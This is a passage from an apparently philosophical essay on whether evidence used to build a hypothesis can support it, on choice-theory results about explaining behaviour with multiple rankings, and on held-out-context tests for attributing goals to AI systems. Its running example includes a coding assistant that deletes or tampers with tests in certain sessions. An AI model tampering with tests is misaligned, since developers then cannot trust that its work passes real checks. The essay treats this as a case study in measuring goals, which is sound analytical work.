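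Mayo says that a dent in her 1976 Camaro first convinced her that evidence used to arrive at a hypothesis can also support it. A search near the scene turned up a car whose tail fin matched the dent, so the dent both led to the culprit and was evidence against him. Velikovsky's hypothesis of collective amnesia lacks this kind of support, because he would have inferred it whether or not anyone had forgotten anything. Researchers who hunt for correlations have a milder form of the problem. If they look through twenty unrelated factors, they will find at least one "significant" result more than half the time.

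To apply Mayo's account to an index rule, we look at the search that produced the rule. If the assistant's developers were willing to accept any combination of features, they would have found one that picked out the nine bad sessions, even if it had nothing to do with deleting tests. If they checked only whether the assistant could edit the test files, because the training records had suggested that feature, they might easily have found that it didn't match the bad sessions. In that case the nine sessions support the permission rule, even though the developers had seen the sessions before they wrote the rule down.

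Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober objected that Mayo's test would rule out ordinary weighing, because someone with a reliable scale always reports a weight that fits the reading, whatever the object weighs. Mayo replied that we should apply the test to the particular weight reported. A reliable scale would very probably not have shown three ounces if the object had weighed five.

Steele and Werndl object instead that Mayo is to some extent answering a different question from Worrall's, which is whether data favour one general theory over another. Her harmless cases do take the general theory for granted, since nobody doubted that the class had an average score or that some car had made the dent. Whether a trained network has two goals is in doubt, so these cases are more useful for locating a boundary than for arguing that one exists. Mayo also concedes that even statisticians often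 have no clear way to calculate how double use changes the chance of error, and any figure for a search through a log of conversations will be rough.

### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober attribute the problem with accommodation to overfitting. Data contain errors and accidents, so even a good theory rarely fits them perfectly. A theory that fits too closely probably reflects some of the accidents, which will not recur. They therefore consider accommodation a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting.

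They imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Annie Accommodator builds her theory on all of the data, while Penny Predictor builds hers on the first part and then accurately predicts the rest. If Annie and Penny propose the same theory, or if we can examine both theories and correct for their complexity, it doesn't matter how each scientist arrived at hers. But if we don't know what the theories are or how the scientists constructed them, Penny's success is a reason to expect her theory to predict better than Annie's.

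One such correction comes from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A model's score is

log Pr(data | best-fitting version) − *k*

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, and a higher score means that the model should predict better. Six rooms are too few for the formula to be reliable, but they show how it works. The owner's list of rooms fits the log perfectly, so the first term is 0, but the list has a separate setting for each room and scores −6. A single cut-off also fits perfectly and scores −1. The hypothesis that the robot tosses a fair coin in each room has no settings and gives the log a probability of 1/64, for a score of about −4.2. The list of rooms therefore does worse than the coin.

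Cross-validation is another guard against overfitting. The researcher leaves out one data point, fits the model to the others, measures the error in its prediction of the omitted point, and repeats this for every point. In Steele and Werndl's example with six measurements, a model with two variables fits the whole set better than a model with only one of them. But its predictions of the omitted points are off by 19.0 on average, compared with 13.8 for the simpler model. Each measurement helps fit the model in some rounds and tests it in another, so a complete ban on double use would rule out this standard precaution.

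Neither guard helps much if the researcher hides part of the search. A cut-off on battery level has one parameter, and so does a cut-off on humidity or hours since the last phone call. An owner who tried forty such quantities before finding one that separated the rooms could still present a rule with one parameter. Readers who do not know about the other thirty-nine cannot correct for them, and these readers have the most to learn from a successful prediction.

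### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians represent belief by probabilities and update them as evidence comes in. For two hypotheses *H* and *J* and evidence *E*, the rule is

Pr(*H* | *E*) / Pr(*J* | *E*) = [Pr(*E* | *H*) / Pr(*E* | *J*)] × [Pr(*H*) / Pr(*J*)]

Bayes' theorem compares hypotheses by how probable each made the evidence and how probable each was beforehand. The date on which someone thought of a hypothesis is not part of the calculation. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction was "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that we mistake the force of that reason for that of prediction. Colin Howson has defended a similar view.

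Post hoc indexing does badly on this formula even though the formula ignores when a hypothesis was proposed. Under the 30% rule, the robot's log has a probability of 1. A second hypothesis might be only that there is some cut-off, equally likely to be 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Only 30% and 40% fit the log, so its probability under this hypothesis is 1/5. If a third hypothesis is that each room has its own goal, with all 64 lists equally likely, the log has a probability of 1/64, the same as if the robot tossed coins. The log therefore does not favour separate goals for each room over coin-tossing. Worrall would say the same of data used only to fill in details that a hypothesis leaves open.

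Steele and Werndl construct a case in which the two approaches agree completely. Two formulas each have three unknown numbers, and the first three measurements fix these numbers without making either formula more probable than the other. One formula then implies that the fourth measurement will be 10, and the other implies about 11.1. The fourth measurement is 10, so it alone decides between them. This agreement depends on error-free measurements and suitable starting probabilities. Steele and Werndl find that, in general, Bayesians may use the same data both to fix a model's details and to change its probability.

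Bayesians have their own difficulty with known facts. Once someone is certain of *E*, its probability is 1 and it can no longer raise the probability of anything. Mercury's orbit, which was already known, would then have given Einstein's theory no support. Howson answers by asking what a person would have believed without knowing *E*, but Worrall doubts that anyone can make sense of that question.

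Most of the recent defenders of prediction accept that the order does not matter in itself, and treat it as a sign of something else that does. Patrick Maher imagines someone who watches 99 coin tosses with no obvious pattern, then recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Someone else names all 100 results before the first toss and is right about the first 99. We would trust the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is one in 2⁹⁹, so she very probably has a reliable method, even if we previously thought such a method unlikely. A Bayesian can agree, because her success is additional evidence about how reliable she is.

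Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that heads and tails strictly alternate and both people continue the pattern. In this version, it hardly matters who spoke first. Lange concludes that prediction impresses us in Maher's original because it suggests that the outcomes in a seemingly arbitrary series are connected. If he is right, stating a hypothesis before the evidence comes in adds more support when the hypothesis is a patchwork of exceptions than when it is a simple cut-off. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall argues that even in Maher's analysis, whether the hypothesis or the evidence came first plays no scientifically significant role.

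In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), Mayo rejects the Bayesian premise. A researcher who keeps collecting data until the result looks significant can always get there eventually, even if there is no effect. Many Bayesians hold that the final data provide the same evidence as if she had fixed the sample size in advance. Mayo answers that collecting data this way raises the chance of a false conclusion and so weakens the evidence. A registered plan lets other people see whether this has happened. The same applies to someone who keeps running sessions until an index rule's success rate looks good enough.

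Accommodation may also have an advantage. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that people who already have a hypothesis when they collect data have a motive to make the data fit it, while those who form the hypothesis later had no such motive at the time. He has fraud in mind, but honest developers face a similar temptation. If they have published a rule about when their assistant tampers with tests, they may be too quick to call a doubtful edit tampering. To avoid this, they could have someone who doesn't know the rule judge the transcripts.

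The philosopher Pekka Syrjänen goes further. He finds too little evidence that prediction gains an overall advantage from the usual problems with accommodation, which are overfitting, hunting for chance associations and fudging a theory to fit an awkward result. After also counting the drawbacks of prediction and the benefits of accommodation, he concludes that the two are roughly equal, or that accommodation may even be better at present. His conclusion is about scientific theories in general, and it probably applies less well to goal attribution, where an observer who is free to relabel contexts can easily fudge.

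### Rules gerrymandered in advance

Even if a date alone could show that nobody had fitted a rule to the data, the rule could still be a bad one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the general point with an invented colour word, "grue". Choose some future time *t*. A thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" implies that the emeralds we first examine after *t* will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies that they will be blue. Someone could have written down either hypothesis before seeing any emeralds.

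Suppose somebody deposits the index rule "goal A until Tuesday, goal B after" with a notary on Sunday. The rule satisfies all three readings of independence: it came before the behaviour, its author used no record of the behaviour, and anyone with a calendar can work out which goal it makes active. It is also not vacuous, since the system may still be pursuing goal A on Wednesday. On Monday the system pursues goal A, as the rule predicted, but this gives us no reason to expect goal B on Wednesday.

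Goodman showed that how complicated a rule looks depends on the vocabulary used to state it. In terms of goals A and B, "A until Tuesday and B after" looks more complicated than "always A". But someone whose basic terms are A* ("A until Tuesday and B after") and B* ("B until Tuesday and A after") will describe the first rule as "always A*" and the second as "A* until Tuesday and B* after". She will also count parameters differently. Goodman's own solution was to extend to new cases the terms that people have often used successfully in past predictions, such as "green". Terms for the goals of trained networks have a much shorter record of such use.

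On Mayo's account, Monday's success is weak evidence for the rule because the system would have behaved the same way on Monday if the second half of the rule had been false. That half is still untested. A Bayesian would give the rule a low prior probability, but needs a reason for doing so. Dellsén observes that successful prediction cannot support the claim that a hypothesis is unified when we already know that it combines unrelated parts. The rule would be sensible, however, if engineers planned to install new software on Tuesday that rewarded the system for pursuing B.

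An early date counts for even less if the author has deposited several rules. Someone who deposits seven, each predicting a change of goals on a different day of the week, will have one correct rule whichever day the system changes goals. Readers need to know about the other six, even though the notary's stamp on the correct one is genuine.

### Which kind of independence the arguments support

The requirement that a hypothesis come before the evidence has little support. Worrall and the Bayesians deny that the order matters in itself, and Mayo allows hypotheses that come after the data. Maher gives a reason to treat a hypothesis's early date as a sign of a reliable method, and Hitchcock and Sober give outsiders a reason to value an early date when they cannot see how someone arrived at a rule. An early date matters less for a developer who can show every rule she tried than for one who shows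 only the last.

Worrall supports the version of the data reading in which what matters is whether the behaviour was needed to draw the boundary. If it was, the behaviour can support the boundary, but usually not the claim that the goals differ on either side of it. Mayo would make an exception when the search would probably have failed if the rule had been wrong, and Hitchcock and Sober would make one when something has kept the rule from overfitting. In practice, both exceptions require a record of the search.

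The Bayesian objection leaves only the computability reading and a judgement of how plausible the rule was beforehand. The other accounts also require computability, because an index rule that can't be computed until the response is known could never have failed. The Tuesday rule is computable, came early and used no data, but an observer should still find out what is due to happen on Tuesday, or wait until Wednesday, before relying on it.

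## What choice theory proves about free and fixed context labels

The post hoc account of the cleaning robot would have fitted any of 64 possible logs, because it gave each room its own goal. Economists have proved a similar, more general result about agents that choose from menus. Their framework also lets us count the behaviours a description rules out once we fix its contexts.

Let *X* be a set of *N* alternatives, such as the dishes a kitchen can cook. A menu is any non-empty subset of *X*, and a choice function *c* picks one alternative *c*(*A*) from every menu *A*. Choice functions are usually explained by a single ranking of the alternatives, with the agent always choosing the highest-ranked one on the menu. Such a ranking exists if and only if the choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that an alternative chosen from one menu is also chosen from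 every smaller menu that contains it. Under IIA, someone who orders steak from a menu of steak, chicken and fish still orders steak when the fish runs out.

People sometimes violate IIA. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) asked how far several rankings, which they call rationales, could explain such choices. A set of rationales explains a choice function if, on every menu, the chosen alternative is ranked best by at least one of them. In goal attribution, the rationales are goals, the menus are situations, and the index rule may assign any goal to any menu.

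### Why N − 1 rankings are always enough

With *N* alternatives, *N* rankings can explain everything if each alternative is at the top of one ranking. Whatever the agent chooses, the ranking headed by that alternative explains the choice "retrospectively", as Kalai and colleagues remark. The same *N* rankings work for every possible choice function, so an observer could write them all down before seeing any behaviour. But she could find out which ranking applied to a menu only by seeing what the agent chose from it.

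Their first theorem improves on this slightly, by showing that *N* − 1 rankings are always enough. The proof is short:

1. Pick an alternative *b* that the agent does not choose from the full set *X*.
2. For each of the other *N* − 1 alternatives, write a ranking that puts it first and *b* second, with the rest in any order.
3. If the agent chooses something other than *b* from a menu, the ranking headed by that alternative explains the choice.
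4. If the agent chooses *b*, the menu cannot be the full set, so some alternative *x* is missing from it. The ranking headed by *x* has *b* in second place, which makes *b* the best alternative available.

The second theorem is that almost all choice functions need this many rankings, in the sense that the proportion that fewer than *N* − 1 rankings can explain tends to zero as *N* grows. To see why, suppose that *N* − 2 rankings explain an agent's choices. Kalai and colleagues show that we can assume each has a different alternative at the top, so at least two alternatives top none of them. One of these two, *a*, is above the other, *b*, in at most half of the rankings. Take any menu that contains *a*, *b* and the top alternatives of all the rankings that put *a* above *b*. The agent can never choose *a* from this menu, because the top alternative is above it in those rankings and *b* is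 above it in the others.

With 20 alternatives, there are at least 512 such menus. An agent choosing at random would have at least a 1 in 20 chance of taking *a* from each one, so it would be very unlikely to avoid *a* every time. The proof also has to account for all the ways of selecting *a*, *b* and the top alternatives, but its formula still implies that 18 rankings can explain fewer than 0.2% of the choice functions on 20 alternatives.

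An agent is unusual if a few rankings explain all of its choices among many alternatives. Kalai and colleagues therefore measure how meaningful the explanation is by the smallest number of rankings it needs, with fewer being better. But it is hard to show that a few rankings explain every choice, because 20 alternatives make more than a million menus. An observer who has seen the agent choose from only a handful of menus will need few rankings whatever the agent is like.

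### Dinner with three dishes

Kalai and colleagues take an example from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book on game theory. A customer chooses chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but steak when it also has frog's legs. This violates IIA, and the example is simple enough that we can count every alternative pattern of behaviour.

Three dishes make three menus of two and one menu of three, leaving out single-dish menus, which offer no choice. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions. Three dishes can be ranked in six ways, and each ranking produces a different choice function, so the hypothesis that the customer has one ranking fits 6 of the 24. With four dishes, it would fit only 24 of 20,736.

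Suppose the customer has two rankings, and the observer decided in advance that the first applies when frog's legs are on the menu and the second when they are not. The first ranking covers three menus and can produce only five patterns of choices from them.

| Ranking when frog's legs are on the menu | Chicken or frog's legs | Steak or frog's legs | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| frog's legs first, the others in either order | frog's legs | frog's legs | frog's legs |
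| chicken, frog's legs, steak | chicken | frog's legs | chicken |
| chicken, steak, frog's legs | chicken | steak | chicken |
| steak, frog's legs, chicken | frog's legs | steak | steak |
| steak, chicken, frog's legs | chicken | steak | steak |

The second ranking applies only to the menu of steak and chicken, where it can produce either choice, so the two rankings together can produce 5 × 2 = 10 choice functions. A single ranking fits six of these, and the dinner is one of the other four.

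If the observer may instead divide the menus between the two rankings however she likes, the first theorem applies. With *N* = 3, two rankings are enough to explain any of the 24 choice functions. Suppose a customer picks chicken over steak, steak over frog's legs, frog's legs over chicken, and chicken from the full menu. The fixed division cannot explain this, because he picks chicken from the full menu but frog's legs when the only other dish is chicken. With a free division, the observer can use the rankings "chicken, frog's legs, steak" and "steak, frog's legs, chicken". She then has to say that when the customer picked frog's legs over chicken, he most wanted steak, which wasn't on the menu.

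In an intermediate case, the observer must divide the menus by whether they contain a particular dish, but may pick the dish after seeing the choices. Each of the three possible divisions fits the six choice functions that come from a single ranking, plus four that neither of the other divisions fits. She can therefore fit 6 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 18 choice functions.

| Hypothesis | Choice functions it fits, out of 24 |
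|---|---|
| One ranking | 6 |
| Two rankings, divided by frog's legs | 10 |
| Two rankings, divided by a dish picked afterwards | 18 |
| Two rankings, divided freely | 24 |

The last three hypotheses all attribute two goals to the customer. They differ only in how freely the observer can say when each goal applies, which determines what she can predict. If she has fixed the division by whether the menu includes frog's legs, and has seen the customer take steak from the full menu, she can predict that he will also take steak when the chicken runs out. If she is free to divide the menus in any way, she can't predict this, because the smaller menu might fall under the other goal.

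The economist Amartya Sen suggested a reason for dividing the menus by whether they include frog's legs. A kitchen that serves them may be a good one, so the customer can learn something about the steak from the menu. On this explanation, the customer may want a good meal whichever menu he sees, and the frog's legs change only what he believes.

### Why counting goals is not enough

The number of rankings is a crude measure of an explanation, as Kalai and colleagues admit. For one thing, choices described with two goals may need only one ranking. Suppose a company buys from the greenest supplier available if that supplier meets an environmental standard, and otherwise from the cheapest. A single ranking gives the same choices, even though the policy sounds like two goals with a rule for switching between them. The ranking puts the suppliers that meet the standard first, from most to least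 green, and then the rest, from cheapest to most expensive.

A small change to the rule makes a second ranking necessary. Suppose the company buys from the greenest supplier unless that supplier is over budget, in which case it buys from the cheapest. It then chooses a fairly green supplier within its budget over a cheaper, dirtier one. But if an even greener supplier that is over budget joins the list, the company switches to the dirtier one. This violates IIA, so no single ranking can explain both choices.

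The opposite problem is that a simple habit may need many rankings. Daniel McFadden, another economist, mentioned people who order the second-cheapest wine in a restaurant. Kalai and colleagues prove that always choosing the second-best of *N* alternatives takes log₂*N* rankings, rounded up. For four wines, numbered from the cheapest, two rankings that work are 2, 1, 4, 3 and 3, 4, 1, 2. Sixteen wines need four rankings. These rankings don't resemble the obvious explanation that the diner wants to save money but thinks the cheapest wine is undrinkable. A voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left–right scale needs even more rankings, over 40 for 100 candidates.

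Finding the smallest set of rankings can also be hard. In *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2007) prove that the problem is NP-complete when the observed choices come from an arbitrary collection of menus, as they do in a log of real behaviour, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

*Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) describes the model of multiple rationales as non-testable. Kalai and colleagues called for more "structured" versions, and noted that the two rankings in the dinner example are appealing partly because it is easy to say when each applies. According to *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026), much of the later theory of imperfectly rational choice followed from their paper. One influential example is Manzini and Mariotti's "rational shortlist method", in which the agent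 eliminates some alternatives by one criterion and then chooses among the rest by another.

Shortlisting uses two criteria but has no contexts, since the agent applies both criteria to every menu in the same order. With three dishes, it fits 12 of the 24 choice functions. Six of these come from single rankings, and in the other six the choices between pairs form a cycle. Shortlisting cannot explain the dinner if the customer also prefers chicken to frog's legs. Neither of the other dishes can then eliminate chicken, and chicken beats each of them by one criterion or the other, so it should win on the full menu too. These choices therefore give an observer a reason to prefer a model with contexts to shortlisting.

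### Contexts that an observer can see

In the results so far, an observer knows only the menu in each situation. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) add a frame, which is an observable feature of the situation that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives. Examples are the order of candidates on a ballot and the option that a shopping website selects by default. An extended choice function picks an alternative from each pair (*A*, *f*) of a menu and a frame. In one type, which they call a salient consideration function, each frame triggers a particular ranking. This is a context-indexed goal model whose index rule depends on the frame.

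Suppose our restaurant has a television, and a customer's ranking may depend on whether it is on. The observer sees all the choices under both conditions, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible patterns. Allowing one ranking for each condition accounts for 6 × 6 = 36 of them, or one in sixteen.

If the observer cannot see the frames, this advantage disappears. She knows only which alternatives the agent sometimes chooses from each menu, and Salant and Rubinstein show that, without further restrictions, frames can explain any such record. They construct one frame for each alternative. In the frame for *x*, the agent chooses *x* from every menu where the record shows that it sometimes does. As with the retrospective rankings, the observer can find out which frame applied only by looking at the choice.

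A visible frame can be useless if it never recurs. An observer who treats the exact minute of each order as its frame has only one choice per frame, and she can explain each choice by a ranking with the ordered item at the top. She needs to see choices from different menus in the same frame, or else limit how a frame can affect choices.

Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, restrict how frames can affect choice. In their example, a shop's products stay the same but some carry a label, such as "Amazon's Choice". With two products, *a* and *b*, there are four ways to assign the labels and 2⁴ = 16 possible choice functions. If each assignment could have its own ranking, all 16 would fit. Cheung and Masatlioglu assume instead that a label can only make its own product more attractive, which leaves six. Their assumption rules out, for example, a shopper who buys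 *b* when nothing has a label but *a* when only *b* has one. Allowing the robot's owner only a single battery cut-off was a restriction of the same kind.

Frames can also affect an agent's choices without affecting its goal. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, the frame is the number of alternatives the agent has time to consider. The agent notices alternatives in a fixed order until it reaches that number, then chooses the one it likes best among them. An observer can learn the order of attention by offering every pair of alternatives with time to consider only one, and the preferences by offering every pair again with time for both. With ten alternatives, this takes 90 observations, which determine the choice for all 5,120 combinations of a menu and a number. An observer who can't see the number can't tell which order is attention and which is preference, because both affect the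 recorded choices in the same way.

### Where the object ends and the condition begins

Salant and Rubinstein warn that some features look like frames but are part of what the agent is choosing. A matchmaker may pick different men for different women without any framing effect, because each match is a different outcome. Anyone using their model must therefore decide which features belong to the alternatives and which to the frame.

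Bernheim and Rangel (2008) discuss this decision at length in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. Their framework is similar, but they use it to judge whether people are better or worse off. They call a feature of the situation an ancillary condition if it may affect the choice but a social planner would ignore it when evaluating the result. Typical examples are the time of the choice and the way someone presents the options.

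They admit that the line is hard to draw. In principle, almost any feature of a decision could count as a characteristic of the objects. But if we included every feature, each object would be available in only one decision, and we could learn little about one decision from the choice made in another. They say "practical considerations" force us to describe objects more narrowly.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. If a planner has to give a person either a red car or a green one, the colours stay the same whoever chooses, so colour can be part of the object. Suppose instead that a person prefers *x* to *y* when choosing on the day, but *y* to *x* when choosing a day early. Relabelling the options as "*x* chosen by this person on the day" and so on would remove the inconsistency, but when the planner chooses, the options become "*x* chosen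 by the planner", and the person has never chosen among those. Bernheim and Rangel therefore treat the time of choice as an ancillary condition and accept that the person's choices conflict. They add that other analysts may want to draw the line between objects and ancillary conditions elsewhere.

This test suits a planner who wants to choose on someone's behalf. Someone predicting a system's behaviour does not have the planner's reason to leave out the conditions of choice, and may need them. But she needs descriptions that can apply to more than one decision because, as Bernheim and Rangel argue, if every situation contains its own unique objects, nothing the system does in one can contradict what it does in another.

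In a later article, Bernheim shows that people may agree on the line and still disagree about the goal. He imagines a family who agree on a formula that correctly describes people's choices. The formula gives each option two scores, rules out options whose second score is too low, and selects the one left with the highest first score. The father thinks the first score measures how noticeable an option is and the second how much people want it. The mother thinks the reverse, and their daughter thinks that people want both things and struggle to reconcile them. All three make the same predictions. Bernheim complains that behavioural economics has too many degrees of freedom and that its theories are "hard to kill", even when they make different predictions.

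### Redescribing the alternatives

Instead of adding contexts, an observer can keep a single ranking and change the description of what the agent ranks. In Sen's best-known example, a guest offered a small and a medium slice of cake takes the small one. When a large slice is also offered, she takes the medium one. Her choices violate IIA if the slices are described only by size. But she may be trying not to seem greedy, and taking the medium slice is greedy only when no larger slice is available.

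*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) examines attempts to restore consistency in this way. One attempt describes each option as the guest's slice together with the slices left for others. The two plates then have no options in common, so IIA no longer applies and therefore can't fail. The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without constraints on how we interpret the consequences of a choice, we can always satisfy the axioms, and the theory becomes empty.

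Redescribing outcomes gives an observer exactly the same freedom as using context labels. In the dinner example, we could distinguish "steak with frog's legs on the menu" from "steak without frog's legs on the menu", and likewise for chicken. One ranking of these finer outcomes fits 10 of the 24 choice functions, the same 10 that two rankings fit when we divide the menus by whether they include frog's legs. If we describe each dish by the whole menu it came from, one ranking fits all 24. We therefore can't measure how much freedom an observer has used by counting goals, because she can move the contexts into the description of a single goal.

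Some redescriptions rule out more than the original description. Suppose we describe the slices of cake only as largest, second-largest and so on. With three sizes of cake there are again 24 choice functions, but only four of them fit a single ranking of these descriptions. Such a ranking implies, for instance, that a guest who takes the smaller of two slices will take the smaller of any two. The redescription is informative because the same few terms apply to every plate.

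Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out the philosopher John Broome's argument for a general restriction on redescription. In the argument's example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. No ranking fits these preferences. Maurice replies that staying at home is cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. He therefore has four alternatives, which he ranks from best to worst as home (rather than Rome), Rome, mountaineering, and home (rather than mountaineering).

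Broome saw that if this reply is always allowed, any set of preferences is consistent. He proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Whether Maurice is consistent then depends on whether it is rational to care about this kind of cowardice. Alternatively, Broome suggested, we could distinguish outcomes as finely as we like but require people to be indifferent between two outcomes when the difference gives no rational ground for a preference.

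James Dreier objected that a preference Maurice could rationally have may not be the one that moved him. Maurice may never have noticed that his preferences were circular. Dreier would ask him whether he cares about the difference between the outcomes. This version distinguishes outcomes only if the agent actually has a preference between them. Baccelli and Mongin consider it the best of the principles they discuss, but they point out that an agent's preferences can be hard to find out. A guest can probably say whether she was being polite, but people who choose between complicated gambles may not even understand the theorist's description of the outcomes.

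Broome's principle is also a poor guide to prediction when a system responds to things that nobody has reason to care about. The coding assistant in the earlier example deleted tests when the user's surname began with a vowel. A preference based on surnames is hard to call rational, so the principle would stop the developers from distinguishing sessions by surname, even though that distinction had correctly predicted twenty new sessions. They would do better with a principle that excludes descriptions for being tailored to the choices, whether or not the differences are worth caring about.

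Baccelli and Mongin prefer to judge a redescription by connecting it to a developed theory. For Sen's cake, they use Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura's theory of choice under social norms, in which a norm forbids certain options in a given set and the agent chooses from the rest. If the norm forbids the largest slice and the guest otherwise likes cake, the theory predicts that she will take the second-largest from any plate. But an observer who is allowed to write the norm afterwards can say that it forbade every slice except the one the guest took. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that even with this theory, redescription rescues the consistency conditions only trivially. A norm stated before tea is still useful to an observer who wants to predict the guest's choice rather than defend an axiom, because the observer can check it against the slice the guest takes.

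### How finely to describe a goal

Descriptions of goals raise the same problem as descriptions of alternatives. Rajcic and Søgaard ask what a mouse wants when it runs towards some cheese. It might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, one of the proteins in the cheese, or just to stop being hungry. More generally, suppose we describe a goal by listing propositions that would be true if the system achieved it. They ask how we could tell that the system has this goal and not one with a further proposition on the list. They think this is very hard in general, and that definitions precise enough to settle it would be impractical outside toy examples. This difficulty is one of their reasons for concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a measurement shows only how well a particular model fits the system.

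This objection matters for context labels because a sufficiently detailed goal can include any context. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese in the morning and to its nest in the afternoon. One observer attributes two goals to it and uses the clock as an index rule. Another attributes the single goal of being near the cheese in the morning and in its nest in the afternoon. Both observers make the same predictions. If the mouse goes to its nest one rainy morning, the first observer can add a context for rain, and the second can add "unless it is raining" to the goal. A rule against such additions has to restrict the wording of goals as well as the contexts, because otherwise the second observer could still explain everything afterwards.

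One reply is that some levels of detail can be better than others even if none is uniquely correct. An observer who thinks the mouse wants cheddar and one who thinks it wants any cheese disagree about what will happen if someone puts brie in the maze. Feeding the mouse first would help test whether it only wants to stop being hungry. If the observers will only deal with hungry mice and cheddar, all three descriptions give the same predictions and it doesn't matter which they use. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to the view that measures of goal-directedness are useful tools, provided people state the assumptions behind them and use them in suitable settings.

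Bernheim and Rangel similarly argue that their framework works wherever an analyst draws the line between objects and conditions. If two analysts reach different conclusions because they drew it differently, the framework shows where they disagree. Observers of a mouse can likewise choose different levels of detail, as long as each says in advance which changes to the cheese should matter.

But however many cheeses the observers try, some more detailed goals will fit all the results and differ only about untried cheeses, much as "grue" fits every emerald examined so far. The observers have to choose among these goals on other grounds, such as simplicity or what they know about mice. They know much less about which distinctions a trained network is likely to make, so they have less reason to trust a description of its goal beyond the kinds of situation they have tested.

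## How a held-out-context test works

To find out how far they can trust a goal model in new situations, observers set aside some kinds of situation, called held-out contexts, and fit the model to the rest. They write down what the model predicts for the held-out contexts before looking at what the system did there.

Suppose a firm runs one type of cleaning robot in homes, offices and schools, and has logged 1,200 room visits. The firm believes the robot has two goals, tidying rooms and reaching its charger, and wants to know which goal will be active in buildings it hasn't tried. A test could go as follows.

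1. List the candidate context variables and say how to measure each one before the robot acts. The list might include the battery level on entering, the size of the room and whether anyone is in it.
2. Fix the form of the index rule, for example one variable with one cut-off. Say which goals are allowed, and how to work out from a goal what the robot should do.
3. Choose the contexts to hold out, say the schools, and lock away the record of what the robot did there.
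4. Fit the goals and the rule to the homes and offices.
5. Freeze both, and write down what will count as a correct prediction.
6. Predict what the robot did on each visit to a school, using a description of the visit that leaves out the response.
7. Open the record, and compare the score with the scores of some simpler predictors.

In step 4, the firm can work out its rule from the data. It need not know beforehand that the robot switches at 30%, or even that the battery matters. It may try every variable on its list and every cut-off on the homes and offices, as often as it likes, as long as it settles on a rule before anyone opens the record for the schools. What the robot did in the schools must not influence the choice of variable, the cut-off, the wording of the goals or the decision about which visits count. The last of these is easy to overlook. If the robot tidies a school gym with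 its battery at 12%, contrary to the rule, and someone then excludes that visit on the grounds that gyms are not really rooms, the firm has changed the test to fit its rule.

A score of 85% is hard to interpret without the comparisons in step 7. If the robot tidied on 80% of its visits to schools, a predictor that always picks the most common action scores 80%. Another comparison is with a model that has one fixed goal, such as keeping the building tidy for as long as possible. If that model predicts the trips to the charger as well as the two-goal model does, the second goal and the index rule don't improve the predictions.

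The hardest comparison is with a predictor that uses no goals, such as an algorithm that finds the most similar visits in the log and predicts the same action. "It seeks the charger below 30%" and "it drives to the hall cupboard below 30%" give the same predictions as long as the charger is in the hall cupboard. They give different predictions only when somebody moves the charger and the robot can tell where it has gone. A test that distinguishes goals from habits therefore needs some held-out contexts in which the same goal calls for different behaviour.

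### Three ways to divide the log

The firm could instead pick 240 of its 1,200 visits at random and hold those out. This is a good check on whether a rule merely fits chance details of individual visits. But nearly every room will have visits on both sides of the split, so a rule that just lists a goal for each room, such as tidiness for one and the charger for another, may pass too. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a model of taxi drivers' preferences in Pittsburgh that correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a holdout sample. That is good evidence that the model can predict other routes in Pittsburgh, but weaker evidence that it can do so in a city with different roads.

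Splitting the data by the value of a variable tests the form of the rule. The firm could fit a cut-off to the visits that began with the battery at 15% or more, and then predict the rest. A single cut-off at 30% implies that the robot will seek its charger on every held-out visit. If it instead rushes to finish the room when its battery is nearly flat, a single cut-off is the wrong form of rule, however well 30% fitted the other visits. The firm shouldn't hold out everything below 40%, because it would then have few or no examples of the robot seeking its charger to learn from.

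Holding out whole kinds of context, such as all the schools, comes closest to the owner's original question about the nursery. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of people's preferences to the control group of a field experiment and used it to predict accurately how the treatment group would change its behaviour. This kind of split can also expose a variable that stands in for the real one, as users' surnames may have for the coding assistant. A random split of one company's sessions would probably miss such a variable.

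The drawback is that few kinds of context are available. If 300 school visits all come from one school, they are not 300 separate tests of whether the rule works in schools, because anything odd about that school affects them all.

### How often an irrelevant variable fits

Take the robot's original log of six rooms, and 20 yes/no variables that have nothing to do with its behaviour, such as whether the room's name has an even number of letters. Treat each variable as a fair coin that someone tosses once for each room. A given variable matches the log with probability 1/64. It matches the log in reverse with probability 1/64 as well, and an owner who is looking for a pattern will accept either. The chance that at least one of the 20 sorts the rooms perfectly is

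1 − (1 − 2/64)²⁰ ≈ 0.47

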